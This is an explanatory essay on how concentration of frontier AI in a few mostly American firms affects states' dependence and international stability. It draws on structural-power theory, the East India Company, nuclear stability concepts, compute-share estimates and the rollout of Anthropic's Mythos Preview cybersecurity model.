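# Private Control of Advanced AI and the Risks to International Stability

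## What kinds of power AI firms hold, and what international stability means

General-purpose AI is software that can do many kinds of task, such as writing, programming and research. A few private companies train the most capable systems, and governments in many countries rely on those systems or on the data centres behind them. Scholars of international relations have begun to ask whether this moves power from states to companies, and whether it makes conflict between states more likely. The answers depend on what "power" and "stability" mean, and people use both words loosely. "Power" can mean wealth or military force, and "stability" can mean anything from world peace to the absence of one particular reason for starting a nuclear war.

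### The firms and the governments

Training and running advanced AI systems takes compute, or processing capacity, which comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. Chip makers supply the hardware. Nvidia in the United States designs many of the chips, and the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes them. Cloud providers, such as Amazon and Microsoft, own data centres and rent computing to other firms and to governments. Frontier firms, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, train AI models at or near the highest capability available. These categories overlap. Google, for example, designs chips, rents out computing and trains frontier models. Most frontier firms keep their trained models on machines they control and sell access to them. Some developers instead publish a model's trained parameters, making it an open-weight model that others can run without the developer's permission.

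A firm's home government is the government with legal authority where the firm is based. For nearly all frontier firms, this is the US or Chinese government. A dependent state is one that relies on an AI or cloud service that a firm outside its jurisdiction controls.

*Silicon Sovereigns* (Chesterman, 2026) suggests that the most important divide in AI may be between public and private, rather than between East and West or North and South. Part of the evidence is that the methods behind systems like ChatGPT began in publicly funded universities, but by 2022 industry released all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford's AI Index tracked. These figures show that companies build most of the significant models, but not whether a company or a government prevails when the two disagree.

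A company can also matter a great deal in world politics without doing anything political. In *The Technopolar World*, a student project at Columbia University, Aiken, Allen and colleagues (2025) sort technology companies' roles into objects, arenas and actors. TSMC is mostly an object, because foreign governments court it for its chips and Taiwan's government guards it as a strategic asset. Facebook was an arena in 2016, when Russian operatives used fake accounts there to reach American voters. A company becomes an actor only when it deliberately uses its own means to bring about a political outcome.

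### Money, services and force

Economic power is the ability to buy things, and to sell what others badly want. Gautam Mukunda reports in a 2026 Bloomberg column that AI billionaires spent more than $29 million on the Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district. Firms and executives backed different candidates, and the winner had co-sponsored a state AI safety bill that the industry opposed. Mukunda thinks the money worked anyway, because every American politician now knows what the industry will spend against someone it dislikes. He may be right, but a single race can't show whether politicians now fear the industry.

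A firm with modest sales can hold a different kind of power if it controls a service that others need. Starlink, the satellite internet service of the American company SpaceX, has more than 42,000 terminals in Ukraine, which serve the army, hospitals, businesses and aid organisations. In February 2023, after reports that Ukrainian forces were using the service to operate drones, SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, objected that the company had never intended it as a weapon. Aiken and colleagues count this as a company acting on its own account. Because there were few other ways to get online in a war zone, Starlink had become a chokepoint, a place in a network that many users must pass through, so that whoever controls it can cut them off.

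The capacity to coerce is the ability to impose penalties on someone who refuses a demand, backed by force if necessary. It normally belongs to states. When Elon Musk's social network X refused to restrict certain accounts in Brazil, Supreme Court judge Alexandre de Moraes had the platform blocked nationwide, and Musk gave in. A company can hurt a customer as much as a fine would by cutting off a service, but the customer may be able to switch to another provider. A company that wants to operate in Brazil can't avoid the country's courts in this way.

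These kinds of power are hard to separate in practice. Wealth is worth little without courts to protect it, and no government can command people for long without money. The distinction still matters because each kind is lost in a different way. A firm can lose sales to a better competitor, or lose its hold over a service when a workable substitute appears, but neither would deprive a state of its army.

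### Structural power

Susan Strange, a British scholar of international political economy (the study of how states and markets shape each other), preferred to distinguish relational from structural power rather than economic from political power. Relational power is the power of A to get B to do something that B would not otherwise do. Germany had it over Sweden in 1940, when it made the neutral country let German troops through. Structural power is the power to shape the conditions under which others must act. In *States and Markets* (1988), quoted in Gwynn's *Trade as a Secondary Structure*, Strange summarized it as "the power to decide how things shall be done". Lloyd's of London had this power because anyone who wanted to insure a very large risk had to follow its practices, even without being threatened.

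Strange located this power in control over security, production, credit and knowledge. She pictured the four as the faces of a pyramid, each supporting the others and none always the foundation. Frontier firms clearly have power over knowledge, since they decide who may use their best models and on what terms. Their power over production grows as offices and laboratories reorganize work around those models. In security, they are suppliers to states that own the weapons. In credit, they depend on others because they need hundreds of billions of dollars in outside money.

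A firm can therefore sell a great deal without governing anyone. If every ministry in Europe bought the same AI system but could switch to another next month, the seller would be rich but have little say over what any ministry did. A firm starts to govern when its choices determine the options of people who cannot leave, for instance when it decides which uses of a model to forbid. Strange's example was oil. In the 1950s and 1960s, the governments of oil-producing states were free to expel the foreign companies, but most could not afford to because the royalties were so much larger than their other income. The companies' hold weakened once those governments had learned the business and saved some of the royalties. By 1973, as Aiken and colleagues recount, Arab producers were using nationalisation and an embargo against the companies to put pressure on the companies' home countries over Israel.

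Strange argued, against colleagues who thought the United States was in decline, that the American government and the corporations dependent upon it had together kept their structural power. Haggart and Germain (2025), in *Strangely inspired*, stress that she never saw such power as belonging to the state alone, and that who exercises it must always be investigated case by case. A US frontier firm's power over a dependent state may therefore be partly the US government's power, exercised through the company. By 1996 Strange had moved towards the bolder view that markets had become the masters of governments on many crucial issues. Reis (2025), in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, draws on this tradition to argue that governments often rely on powerful firms when they might restrain them because the firms add to national strength. The claim that the world is becoming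 "technopolar", with technology companies ranking beside states, goes further than these views.

Strange never defined "structure". Carla Norrlöf, a political economist and one of the critics Haggart and Germain answer, objects that Strange's framework has no clear benchmarks and no convincing account of how one structure affects another. Gwynn complains that Strange ignored international regimes, the agreed rules by which states manage trade and other matters. Haggart and Germain try to repair the theory by giving knowledge more weight and tracing its effects through the other structures. Their version suits AI well, but it still provides no unit for measuring power. An analyst can use Strange's idea to find where a firm might have power over a government, but not to rank OpenAI's power against France's.

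### A company with an army

The East India Company held economic power, control of what others needed and the capacity to coerce, all at once. London merchants founded it in 1600 under a royal charter that gave them a legal monopoly on English trade with Asia. For a century and a half it mostly ran trading posts. Its victory at Plassey in 1757 let it choose a new ruler of Bengal, and in 1765, after another victory at Buxar, the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect Bengal's revenue. It used the taxes to pay soldiers, who won it more land to tax. Mukunda puts the Company's army at about 260,000 men, roughly twice the size of Britain's, and they swore their oath to the Company rather than the Crown. The Company also minted coins and ran courts. When famine struck Bengal in 1769 and 1770, it raised taxes, and at least a million people died, perhaps as many as ten million.

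All of this depended on permission from London. By 1772 the Company needed government loans to stay solvent, and in 1773 Parliament made its directors submit their Indian correspondence on civil, military and revenue matters for scrutiny. The prime minister, Lord North, had wanted to take the territories outright, but opposition in Parliament and the City of London stopped him. By Mukunda's account, nearly a quarter of the House of Commons in the 1770s held Company stock or took its money, which probably made reform harder. A bill to move political control to a parliamentary commission passed the Commons in 1783 but failed in the Lords. A government Board of Control followed in 1784. Parliament ended Company rule only after the Indian Rebellion of 1857. The Government of India Act 1858, as Chesterman describes it, gave the Company's territories, armies and administration to the Crown and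 replaced its directors with a Secretary of State answerable to Parliament. The Company remained as a legal shell until its dissolution in 1874.

Britain had the legal authority to take over the Company all along, but took 85 years from the first serious Act to use it fully. The takeover did not give Indians control of India. When a home government takes control of a company, people abroad who were subject to the company's power may just become subject to the government's instead.

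AI firms resemble the East India Company in some ways. They answer to private owners, exist under the law of a home government that could restrict them or take them over, spend money on politics, and have a role in national defence. OpenAI, for example, signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. But no AI firm rules territory, levies taxes or commands troops, and Aiken and colleagues point out that no company today could lawfully do what the Company did. Mukunda wonders whether drones have made a quarter of a million soldiers unnecessary, and notes that OpenAI works with the defence company Anduril on countering hostile drones. Helping a state shoot down drones, however, does not give OpenAI a force of its own. Chesterman thinks the cultural and political influence of today's technology companies is arguably greater than the Company's was. Even if that is true, a determined court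 can override influence of this kind.

AI firms have one advantage over the East India Company, which needed Parliament to renew its charter. Parliament did so for twenty years at a time, in 1793, 1813 and 1833, and each time had to decide what the Company might do. AI firms operate under ordinary company law, which has no renewal date that would require lawmakers to make that decision.

### What stability means

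The term "stability" comes from nuclear strategy, and strategists have never agreed on what it means. Acton's *Reclaiming Strategic Stability* (2013) cites three meanings listed by Edward Warner, who represented the US Secretary of Defense at the New START arms talks. In the narrowest sense, strategic stability is the absence of incentives to use nuclear weapons first (crisis stability) or to build up a nuclear force (arms-race stability). More broadly, it means that nuclear-armed states are not fighting one another. In the broadest sense, it means a world of peaceful and harmonious relations. PIR Center's *Stability by Any Other Name* (2025) still uses the narrow definition as its baseline and notes that this definition closely follows a joint statement by the Soviet Union and the United States.

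The logic of crisis stability goes back to Thomas Schelling's *Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Suppose two states each have weapons that could destroy the other's weapons. In a crisis, each stands to gain by striking first. Each also knows that the other does, and the fear of being too late gives it another reason to strike. This can lead to a war that neither government wants. Ordinary military precautions can increase the risk. CISSM, a security-studies centre at the University of Maryland, observes that routine steps to ready forces for a possible war can work against the diplomacy meant to prevent it.

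Acton argues that arms races are a slower form of the same phenomenon. A state that fears a first strike can fire within minutes, or put its forces on alert within hours, as China did in October 1969 when its defence minister expected a Soviet attack. It can move existing weapons over months. Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba in 1962 partly because he had learned that the Americans had examined a plan for striking first. It can also build new weapons over years. An opponent may interpret any of these steps as aggression and respond in kind.

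The feared advantage from AI need not be nuclear, so the definitions have to be slightly broader. Crisis stability then means that states have little reason to attack first by any means, and arms-race stability means that they have little reason to race for a capability because a rival might get it. Dependence on shared technology adds a further part, resilience to shocks, which means that a local failure or incident does not spread into a wider crisis. This idea has a precedent in older strategic writing. *Strategic Stability in Europe* repeats a definition of stability as "resistance to sudden change", under which a security relationship can change gradually and manageably but is unlikely to move quickly from peace to war, even in a crisis.

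Acton would probably object to using "stability" this broadly. He wants the term kept narrow because people who mean different things by it argue at cross purposes. Specifying which part of stability is at stake each time avoids this problem. For example, a cloud failure that shuts hospitals in several countries is a failure of resilience, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to launch a missile.

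A more basic objection is that wars come from politics. Albert Wohlstetter and others argued in the 1980s debate over nuclear stability that states do not attack each other merely because they misread the other side's forces. The political scientist Robert Jervis replied that arms controllers had never claimed otherwise, and that crisis instability is dangerous when combined with a political conflict. The same reasoning applies to AI. An AI accident between friendly governments should end in an apology and compensation, but the same accident between the United States and China during a crisis over Taiwan might not.

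Governments also want things other than stability. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* notes that while Schelling was developing the theory of strategic stability, he was also advising President Kennedy on how to use nuclear weapons to coerce an adversary over Berlin. A dependent state might resent its position even when international relations are calm. Strange warned her colleagues against assuming that any international order is better than none, and asked them to look at whose power an order reflects.

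### From concentration to conflict

Private control of AI becomes a danger to stability through a series of steps, any of which may not happen. The first is concentration, where only a few firms can supply the most capable AI or the compute it needs. Concentration leads to dependence if a government builds its work on one of those suppliers and could not replace it quickly enough in a crisis. Dependence gives leverage to whoever can threaten to withdraw the service, which may be the firm or the home government that can give it orders.

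Several kinds of harm can follow. Many systems can fail at once because they share a component, which engineers call a common-mode failure. This requires dependence but not leverage, because nobody has to intend it. A firm's AI can break into computers in another country, whose government must then establish who carried out the act and whether a state is legally responsible for it, a task known as attribution. A rival state that believes a firm is about to give its home government a decisive lead may also decide to race, or to attack the firm, while it still can.

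## Why a few firms control the most capable AI

Frontier AI reaches a government through four layers of supply: chips, the data centres that house and power them, the models that firms train there, and the products and cloud services through which people use the models. Only a few firms can work at the frontier of any one layer. The barriers to entry differ from layer to layer, and so does the chance that a newcomer or a determined state could overcome them.

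### Chips

AI chips do enormous numbers of simple multiplications at once. Nvidia's are the most widely used. Google and Amazon design their own, AMD competes with Nvidia, and Huawei supplies the Chinese market. A new designer would need years of engineering, a place in the queue at a manufacturer such as TSMC, and customers willing to adapt software they wrote for other chips.

Smaller buyers of AI chips also face a barrier. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing behind AI, notes that four or five customers bring in about half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. When chips are scarce, Nvidia has reason to favour these customers, and a start-up or a mid-sized government has little to offer instead.

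China's experience shows how hard it is for even a large state to get around a chip shortage. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Chinese companies' share of the world's AI computing power at just over 5% at the end of 2025, and falling. Huawei recently overtook Nvidia as China's main source, but only after Nvidia's official exports paused. The estimate of China's share leaves out smuggled chips and computing that Chinese firms rent abroad. Smuggling may have brought in more than 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips in 2024, but Chinese firms would need millions to come close to what the American owners have.

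### Data centres

Chips are useful only in a building with enough electricity and cooling. A data centre that Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, has about 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity and cost about $35 billion, by Epoch AI's estimate. OpenAI's total computing drew about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, enough for roughly 1.5 million American homes. A newcomer with the money would still have to find a site where the grid can deliver that much power.

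Most of this capacity belongs to the "hyperscalers", the companies with the largest data-centre fleets. Epoch AI finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone held about a quarter, mostly in chips of its own design. Because chips differ in speed, Epoch converts them into equivalents of one Nvidia chip, the H100, based on how many basic operations each can do per second at its peak. The conversion is rough, since a chip's real usefulness depends on the job.

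The best-known frontier firms mostly rent their compute, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts rented chips as the cloud company's, not the renter's. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the specialist cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Google therefore supplies Anthropic with compute while also competing with it. A frontier firm may decide who can use its model, but another company owns the machines the model runs on. OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly want to own more of their computing, presumably partly for this reason.

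Spending on AI is now comparable to some government budgets. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Japan spent about $55 billion on its military in 2024. The US National Science Foundation, which funds much of the basic research at American universities, has a budget of about $9 billion a year, so a data center like New Carlisle would cost almost four years of its budget.

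These comparisons make the companies look somewhat stronger than they are. A data centre works for several years, while a military has to be paid for every year, and OpenAI is spending money that investors expect to get back. A large state could also afford $35 billion. The United States spends close to $1 trillion a year on its military and could build its own frontier data centres, but the price alone rules this out for most dependent states.

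### Models

Training a model is a fixed cost. The firm pays it before it has any customers, and pays the same amount whether a thousand people or a billion use the model. This cost keeps rising because the computing used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

A firm that already has customers can put the money they pay, and the investment they attract, into its next model. OpenAI's computing power grew about seventeenfold in the two years to the end of 2025. During 2025 it used roughly half of this capacity to serve users and half for research and training. A newcomer has to pay for research and training without any income from serving users. According to Epoch AI, revenue and funding have allowed OpenAI and Anthropic to add computing power faster than the world as a whole.

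A well-funded rival could, in principle, bid for compute that the leading AI developers don't use. OpenAI used only 10 to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and the five best-equipped frontier developers together probably used less than half. The rest runs tasks such as choosing advertisements and ranking posts, or serves cloud providers' other customers. But if the leading developers' share keeps growing, they will eventually be able to add compute only as fast as chip makers expand production, and a newcomer will find less to rent.

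Compute alone isn't enough to produce the most capable model. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, had the largest training run on Epoch's public list, at about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, but it did not take first place in Epoch's ranking of models when it came out in July 2025. GPT-5 took first place a month later with roughly an eighth of the training compute, although Epoch marks its figures for both models as speculative. The difference presumably comes from research skill, data and knowledge gained through a great deal of trial and error. Much of that knowledge exists only in employees' heads, which is why firms compete so hard for a small number of researchers.

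Talent is also the barrier that newcomers have overcome most often. Researchers from Tsinghua University founded the Chinese firm Z.ai in 2019. Its revenue in 2025 was only $105 million, a tiny fraction of what OpenAI spends on computing. Yet CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June 2026. By July investors valued the company at $65 billion. A capable team can evidently get close to the frontier before it has much revenue, if investors believe the revenue will come.

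### Distribution

The leading firms can also reach users more easily. OpenAI serves around a billion users, and Google can show AI answers to everyone who uses its search engine. A newcomer with an equally good model would have to persuade people to change their habits.

Governments will probably get advanced AI mainly through the cloud. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are the three largest cloud providers, and Epoch AI thinks they are almost certainly the three largest in AI as well. They offer models from OpenAI and Anthropic alongside open-weight models. A ministry that already stores its files with one of them can add a model under its existing contract, while a new supplier would have to go through purchasing rules and security checks from the start. A state that picks an open-weight model to avoid depending on an American developer may therefore still run it in an American cloud.

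### Measuring concentration

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage share of the market. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market of a hundred equal firms scores 100. Squaring makes large firms count for much more than small ones. The US merger guidelines of 2023 treat a market that scores above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

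The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures market concentration by adding the squares of firms' percentage shares. If four firms have shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10%, the index is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. The market is concentrated, but a customer can still play four suppliers off against each other. If all four firms are based in one country, that country's share is 100% and the index calculated by country is 10,000. A foreign government could get excellent terms because the four firms compete fiercely, but it would have no alternative if their home government ordered them all to stop serving it.

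Something close to this has happened among the leading developers. The table applies the index to Epoch AI's estimates of the compute that five of them used at the end of 2025.

| Developer | Compute used, in H100 equivalents | Share of the five | Share squared (before rounding) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 28.4% | 809 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 25.8% | 668 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 19.4% | 377 |
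| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 16.3% | 264 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 10.0% | 101 |
| Total | 6,127,000 | 100% | 2,219 |

The index is about 2,200 when calculated by firm, but 10,000 when calculated by country because all five firms are American. The first number is only a rough guide. The estimates have wide margins (Google DeepMind's true figure could be from 1 million to 2.5 million), and the table leaves out Chinese developers and smaller firms, so it describes these five firms rather than the whole market.

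Ownership of compute follows the same pattern. Google's share of about 25% contributes 625 to the index. The other four hyperscalers hold about 46% between them, which adds at least 529, the figure for four equal shares. The index is therefore at least about 1,150 by owner. It is at least 71², or about 5,000, by the owner's home country, counting only the five American hyperscalers. Home country is not quite the same as control, because many of their chips are in other countries, whose governments could in theory seize them.

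Neither version of the index measures how quickly a customer could switch suppliers, which largely determines how dependent the customer is. Counting by country also assumes that a home government can direct all its firms at once, which may not be true in practice.

### How long a lead lasts

The leading model changes often, so size does not completely protect the leaders. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines more than 50 benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for 352 days, from March 2023 until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it. Epoch AI counts 17 leading models between then and June 2026, which stayed on top for a median of about seven weeks, and none has lasted 100 days.

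Epoch ranks models, so a new leader often comes from the same firm as the previous one. OpenAI's o1-mini took the lead in September 2024 and lost it in December to OpenAI's o1, so the company led for 194 days in a row. In the summer of 2025, o3-pro and GPT-5 gave it the lead for another 119 days. Epoch also counts any rise in the top score as a change of leader, even when the difference is within the margin of error. Still, the lead has passed between firms often enough to suggest that none of them is yet far ahead of the rest.

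The lead has passed between firms but stayed in the United States. Epoch AI finds that every leading model since 2023 came from an American developer, while the best Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. A state that depends on foreign AI therefore has reason not to tie itself to one American firm, but it can't conclude that it would manage without any of them.

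### How far behind open-weight models are

Open-weight models are a more serious check on concentration because a developer cannot take back a model that others have already downloaded. Chinese firms publish many of the strongest open-weight models. The further these models lag behind the most capable ones, the less they limit concentration, and official and independent estimates of that lag differ by a factor of two.

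For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model then available and measured how far back one had to go to find a leading model that was not clearly better. The average gap was four months, slightly longer than the three months it had found for January 2023 to October 2025. CAISI tested a single model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier.

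Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of model. Four days before DeepSeek V4 Pro came out, the Chinese firm Moonshot released a higher-scoring open-weight model, Kimi K2.6, which scores 151.4 on Epoch's index against DeepSeek's 149.7. GPT-5, which scores 150.0, came out eight and a half months before DeepSeek V4 Pro. A simple comparison of Epoch's scores therefore places DeepSeek V4 Pro about where CAISI did.

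Epoch is also generous in deciding when an open-weight model has caught up. It recalculates the index many times on random resamples of the test results, and counts the model as caught up if it beats the older leader in at least 5% of the recalculations. If the open-weight model must instead score higher outright, the average lag grows from four months to six.

Differences between the tests probably explain some of the rest. CAISI used its own set of benchmarks. Epoch acknowledges that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers work harder at improving scores on public ones. Any index that relies heavily on public tests will therefore make open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are. Leading firms also keep some of their best models from the public, in some cases because the models are so good at hacking. A comparison of released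 models leaves these out.

Open-weight models lag further behind closed ones on longer tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in July 2026 that GLM-5.2 did about as well on short hacking exercises as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On simulated networks, where a model has to chain many steps into a full attack, it only matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was seven months older. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, takes this as a sign that open-weight models can look strong while generalising less well than closed ones. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells closed models, so he has an interest in this being true. AISI's results fit his view, but they also show that the lag has shrunk from the six to ten months it found in earlier tests.

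The gap may have shrunk again since. In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, which ranked above Claude Opus 4.8 on Arena, a site where users vote on which of two answers they prefer. Opus 4.8 was seven weeks old and had been Anthropic's flagship until June. Kimi K3 cost 40% less, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Moonshot planned to publish the weights within days. The headline goes too far, because votes on single answers are a poor test of whether a model can work alone for hours, which is where AISI had found open-weight models weakest.

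For most government work, such as tax administration, a lag of four months or even eight hardly matters. It could matter a good deal in cyber defence, where an attacker may have a better model. A state that runs an open-weight model also still needs chips and electricity. It would struggle to train a successor, because the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated training compute in the database charted in Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*. Open-weight models have mostly given dependent states a choice of two supplier countries instead of one. That is still an improvement, particularly because the models a state already has would keep working if both countries turned hostile.

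### How experts rate the danger

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries how much harm concentration might do, which can't be determined from market shares. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their ratings. They ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

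The experts considered 24 risks, each rating only those within their own expertise. For each risk, they spread 100 percentage points across five levels of harm it might cause over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible damage on the scale of a global collapse of democracy. They did this once assuming that governments and companies carry on as they are, and once assuming that both make practical, affordable efforts to reduce the risks.

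"Power centralization" ranked fourth for severity, with a mean of 3.47 out of 5, but the ranking means little because the three risks above it all scored 3.49. The experts gave it an 18% chance of causing catastrophic harm if nothing changes (95% confidence interval about 12 to 25%) and an 11% chance with practical mitigations. When all the experts, whatever their field, picked the three risks that worried them most, 23.5% included power centralization. Only weapons and cyberattacks came up more often, at 26.8%.

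I would not lean on the 18%.

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that AI risk specialists, like the experts in their study, often assign higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than people with a record of accurate forecasting do. Some of the experts volunteered for the study, and 79% came from Europe or North America. They disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe, and power centralization was among the risks for which they had little historical evidence to draw on. The definition of power centralization covers the unfair distribution of AI's benefits as well as the concentration of power, so an expert worried mainly about inequality could have rated it highly without considering relations between firms and states.

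The comparison between risks is more useful than the percentages. The same panel was just as worried about competitive dynamics, in which developers or states release unsafe systems to get ahead of each other, and gave this risk a mean severity of 3.49 and a 17% chance of catastrophe. Splitting the market among more firms might reduce the concentration of power but intensify the race. The experts also thought that practical measures would cut the chance of catastrophe by ten percentage points for racing and by seven for concentrated power. One participant's explanation was that the companies developing AI are often also the best placed to capture its benefits, which makes their position hard to reverse by technical means alone.

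## How a firm's decision to grant or refuse a service affects states

A firm that controls a scarce service gains leverage over a government only if ending their business relationship would hurt the government more than the firm. The economist Albert Hirschman made this argument about trade between states in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945).

### Unequal dependence

Hirschman's best-known example was Nazi Germany's trade with south-eastern Europe. By 1938 Germany was buying more than half of Bulgaria's exports, while Bulgaria supplied less than 2% of Germany's imports. Either government was free to end the trade. Ending it would have had little effect on Germany, but Bulgaria would have had to find new buyers for most of its exports.

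Trade can strengthen a state by bringing in useful goods, such as metal for weapons. Hirschman called this the supply effect. He was more interested in the influence effect, which comes from being able to stop trading. This influence grows with how much the other state gains from the trade and how much time and trouble it would take to replace. Germany could gain influence this way without threatening anyone, because Bulgarian exporters had their own reasons to want their government on good terms with Berlin. Officials and contractors who have rebuilt a ministry's work around one company's AI have similar reasons to want their government on good terms with that company.

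When a firm withdraws a service, the state that relied on it can lose far more than the firm does. Suppose a government uses a foreign company's AI service to handle taxes and benefits, and would need 18 months to replace it. If the company withdrew the service, late payments and uncollected tax would cost the government $100 million a month, or $1.8 billion in all. The company would lose the $5 million a month that the government pays it, or $90 million over the same period. In this invented example, the government would lose 20 times as much as the company.

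Suppose the company demands a tax exemption worth $500 million. Giving in would cost the government much less than losing the service. But cutting off the service would cost the company $90 million and bring it no benefit, so the government may decide that the threat is a bluff, even though the damage would be 20 times the company's loss.

Most of the imbalance comes from the 18 months the government needs to switch. If it had a tested substitute and could switch within a month, it would lose only $100 million. The company would still lose $90 million over the 18 months, because a customer that has switched probably won't come back.

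| Time the government needs to switch | Government's loss | Company's loss over 18 months | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | $1,800 million | $90 million | 20 to 1 |
| 6 months | $600 million | $90 million | 6.7 to 1 |
| 1 month | $100 million | $90 million | 1.1 to 1 |
| 1 week | about $23 million | $90 million | about 1 to 4 |

A substitute costs money even when nobody uses it. If the government spends $2 million a month to keep one that could be in use within a month, it pays $36 million over 18 months to reduce its possible loss by $1.7 billion. The substitute is then worth paying for if the chance of a cut-off during those 18 months is above about 2%.

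The company may also have more to lose than one contract. If ten other governments paying the same price became alarmed and left, its loss would rise to $990 million and the ratio would fall below 2 to 1. The government could also retaliate, as Brazil did when it blocked X. But a monthly figure can't capture some losses. If an army lost its communications in the middle of an attack, a substitute that arrived the following week would do little to help.

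### From trading partners to networks

Hirschman looked at pairs of trading partners, while the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, looked at networks, such as those that carry payments or internet traffic. Newcomers to a network tend to connect to the hubs that already have the most connections, so a few hubs handle most of the traffic. A state with legal authority over a hub can gather information from whatever passes through it. Farrell and Newman call this the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could watch every cell. The state can also cut an adversary off, which they call the chokepoint effect.

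One of Farrell and Newman's two cases is SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative through which banks send each other payment instructions. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury used SWIFT's records to trace terrorists' money. In 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under American and European pressure.

To exploit a hub, a state needs suitable domestic institutions and norms as well as legal authority over it, as Farrell and Newman point out. In their other case, the internet, American agencies could collect data from American companies, but the government had no comparable institutions for shutting other countries out.

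In the theory of weaponized interdependence, states coerce others through hubs that companies own. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines the idea more broadly, as any "actor" exploiting its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage. This definition can include a company, which needs no legal authority over a hub it owns. An AI provider can close a customer's account. Depending on the contract and the technical set-up, it may also be able to read what a ministry's staff type into the model, or learn which weaknesses the model has found in the ministry's software.

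### Who received Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that it did not plan to release to the public. The company had used it over several weeks to find thousands of "zero-day" flaws, which a program's own developers don't know about, in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in an operating system known for strong security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years and let an attacker remotely crash any machine running that system.

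Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) named eleven outside partners that would get the model: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic also gave it to more than 40 other organisations. Anthropic chose all the recipients, and said it picked the larger group because they build or maintain critical software. It offered up to $100 million of free use, and the partners promised to share what they learned as far as they were able.

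No government agency was among the named partners, but Anthropic had briefed American officials before the launch, and the National Security Agency, which runs US signals intelligence, received access. The Next Web's *Anthropic's Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree* reports this, and also that the White House objected in late April to a plan to expand the programme to 120 organisations. Britain got more access than most foreign countries. Its AI Security Institute tested the model early, and some British financial institutions were given access that spring.

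Anthropic gave EU bodies no access to its model. It held four or five meetings with the European Commission, the EU's executive, without agreeing on access. It declined to meet members of the European Parliament and officials of ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. Euro area finance ministers demanded access, and the European Central Bank called in banks to discuss the danger.

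OpenAI had already released a cybersecurity model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to thousands of vetted defenders in April, so it could present itself as the more generous supplier. On 11 May it offered the EU its newer GPT-5.5-Cyber, as Tolomia (2026) reported in *OpenAI is offering Europe access to its cybersecurity AI model*. George Osborne, a former British finance minister who led the discussions for OpenAI, said the aim was to defend Europe's institutions and utilities.

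Japan's three largest banks sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model through the US Treasury. On 12 May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met officials of the banks in Tokyo, and the American side indicated that it would look favourably on giving them access, according to the Jiji news agency's *Japan Megabanks Seek Access to Mythos AI Model*. The next day, Nikkei reported that Bessent had probably told the banks they would get it, according to The Star's *Japan's megabanks set to access Anthropic's Mythos as soon as this month* (2026). A source told Reuters that access was expected in about two weeks, according to *Japan megabanks to gain access to Anthropic's Mythos in about two weeks* (2026), also in The Star. Anthropic did not comment, and the reports don't show whether the company or the Treasury first proposed the banks as recipients.

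At the end of May, Commission officials flew to San Francisco to press their case. That weekend Anthropic told them ENISA could join, and Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) first reported this on 1 June. The next day the company announced it was extending the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) gave a new criterion, which was that a successful attack on each partner's code could be catastrophic. It said that for most partners, such an attack could affect more than 100 million people. New members also had to meet Anthropic's own security requirements.

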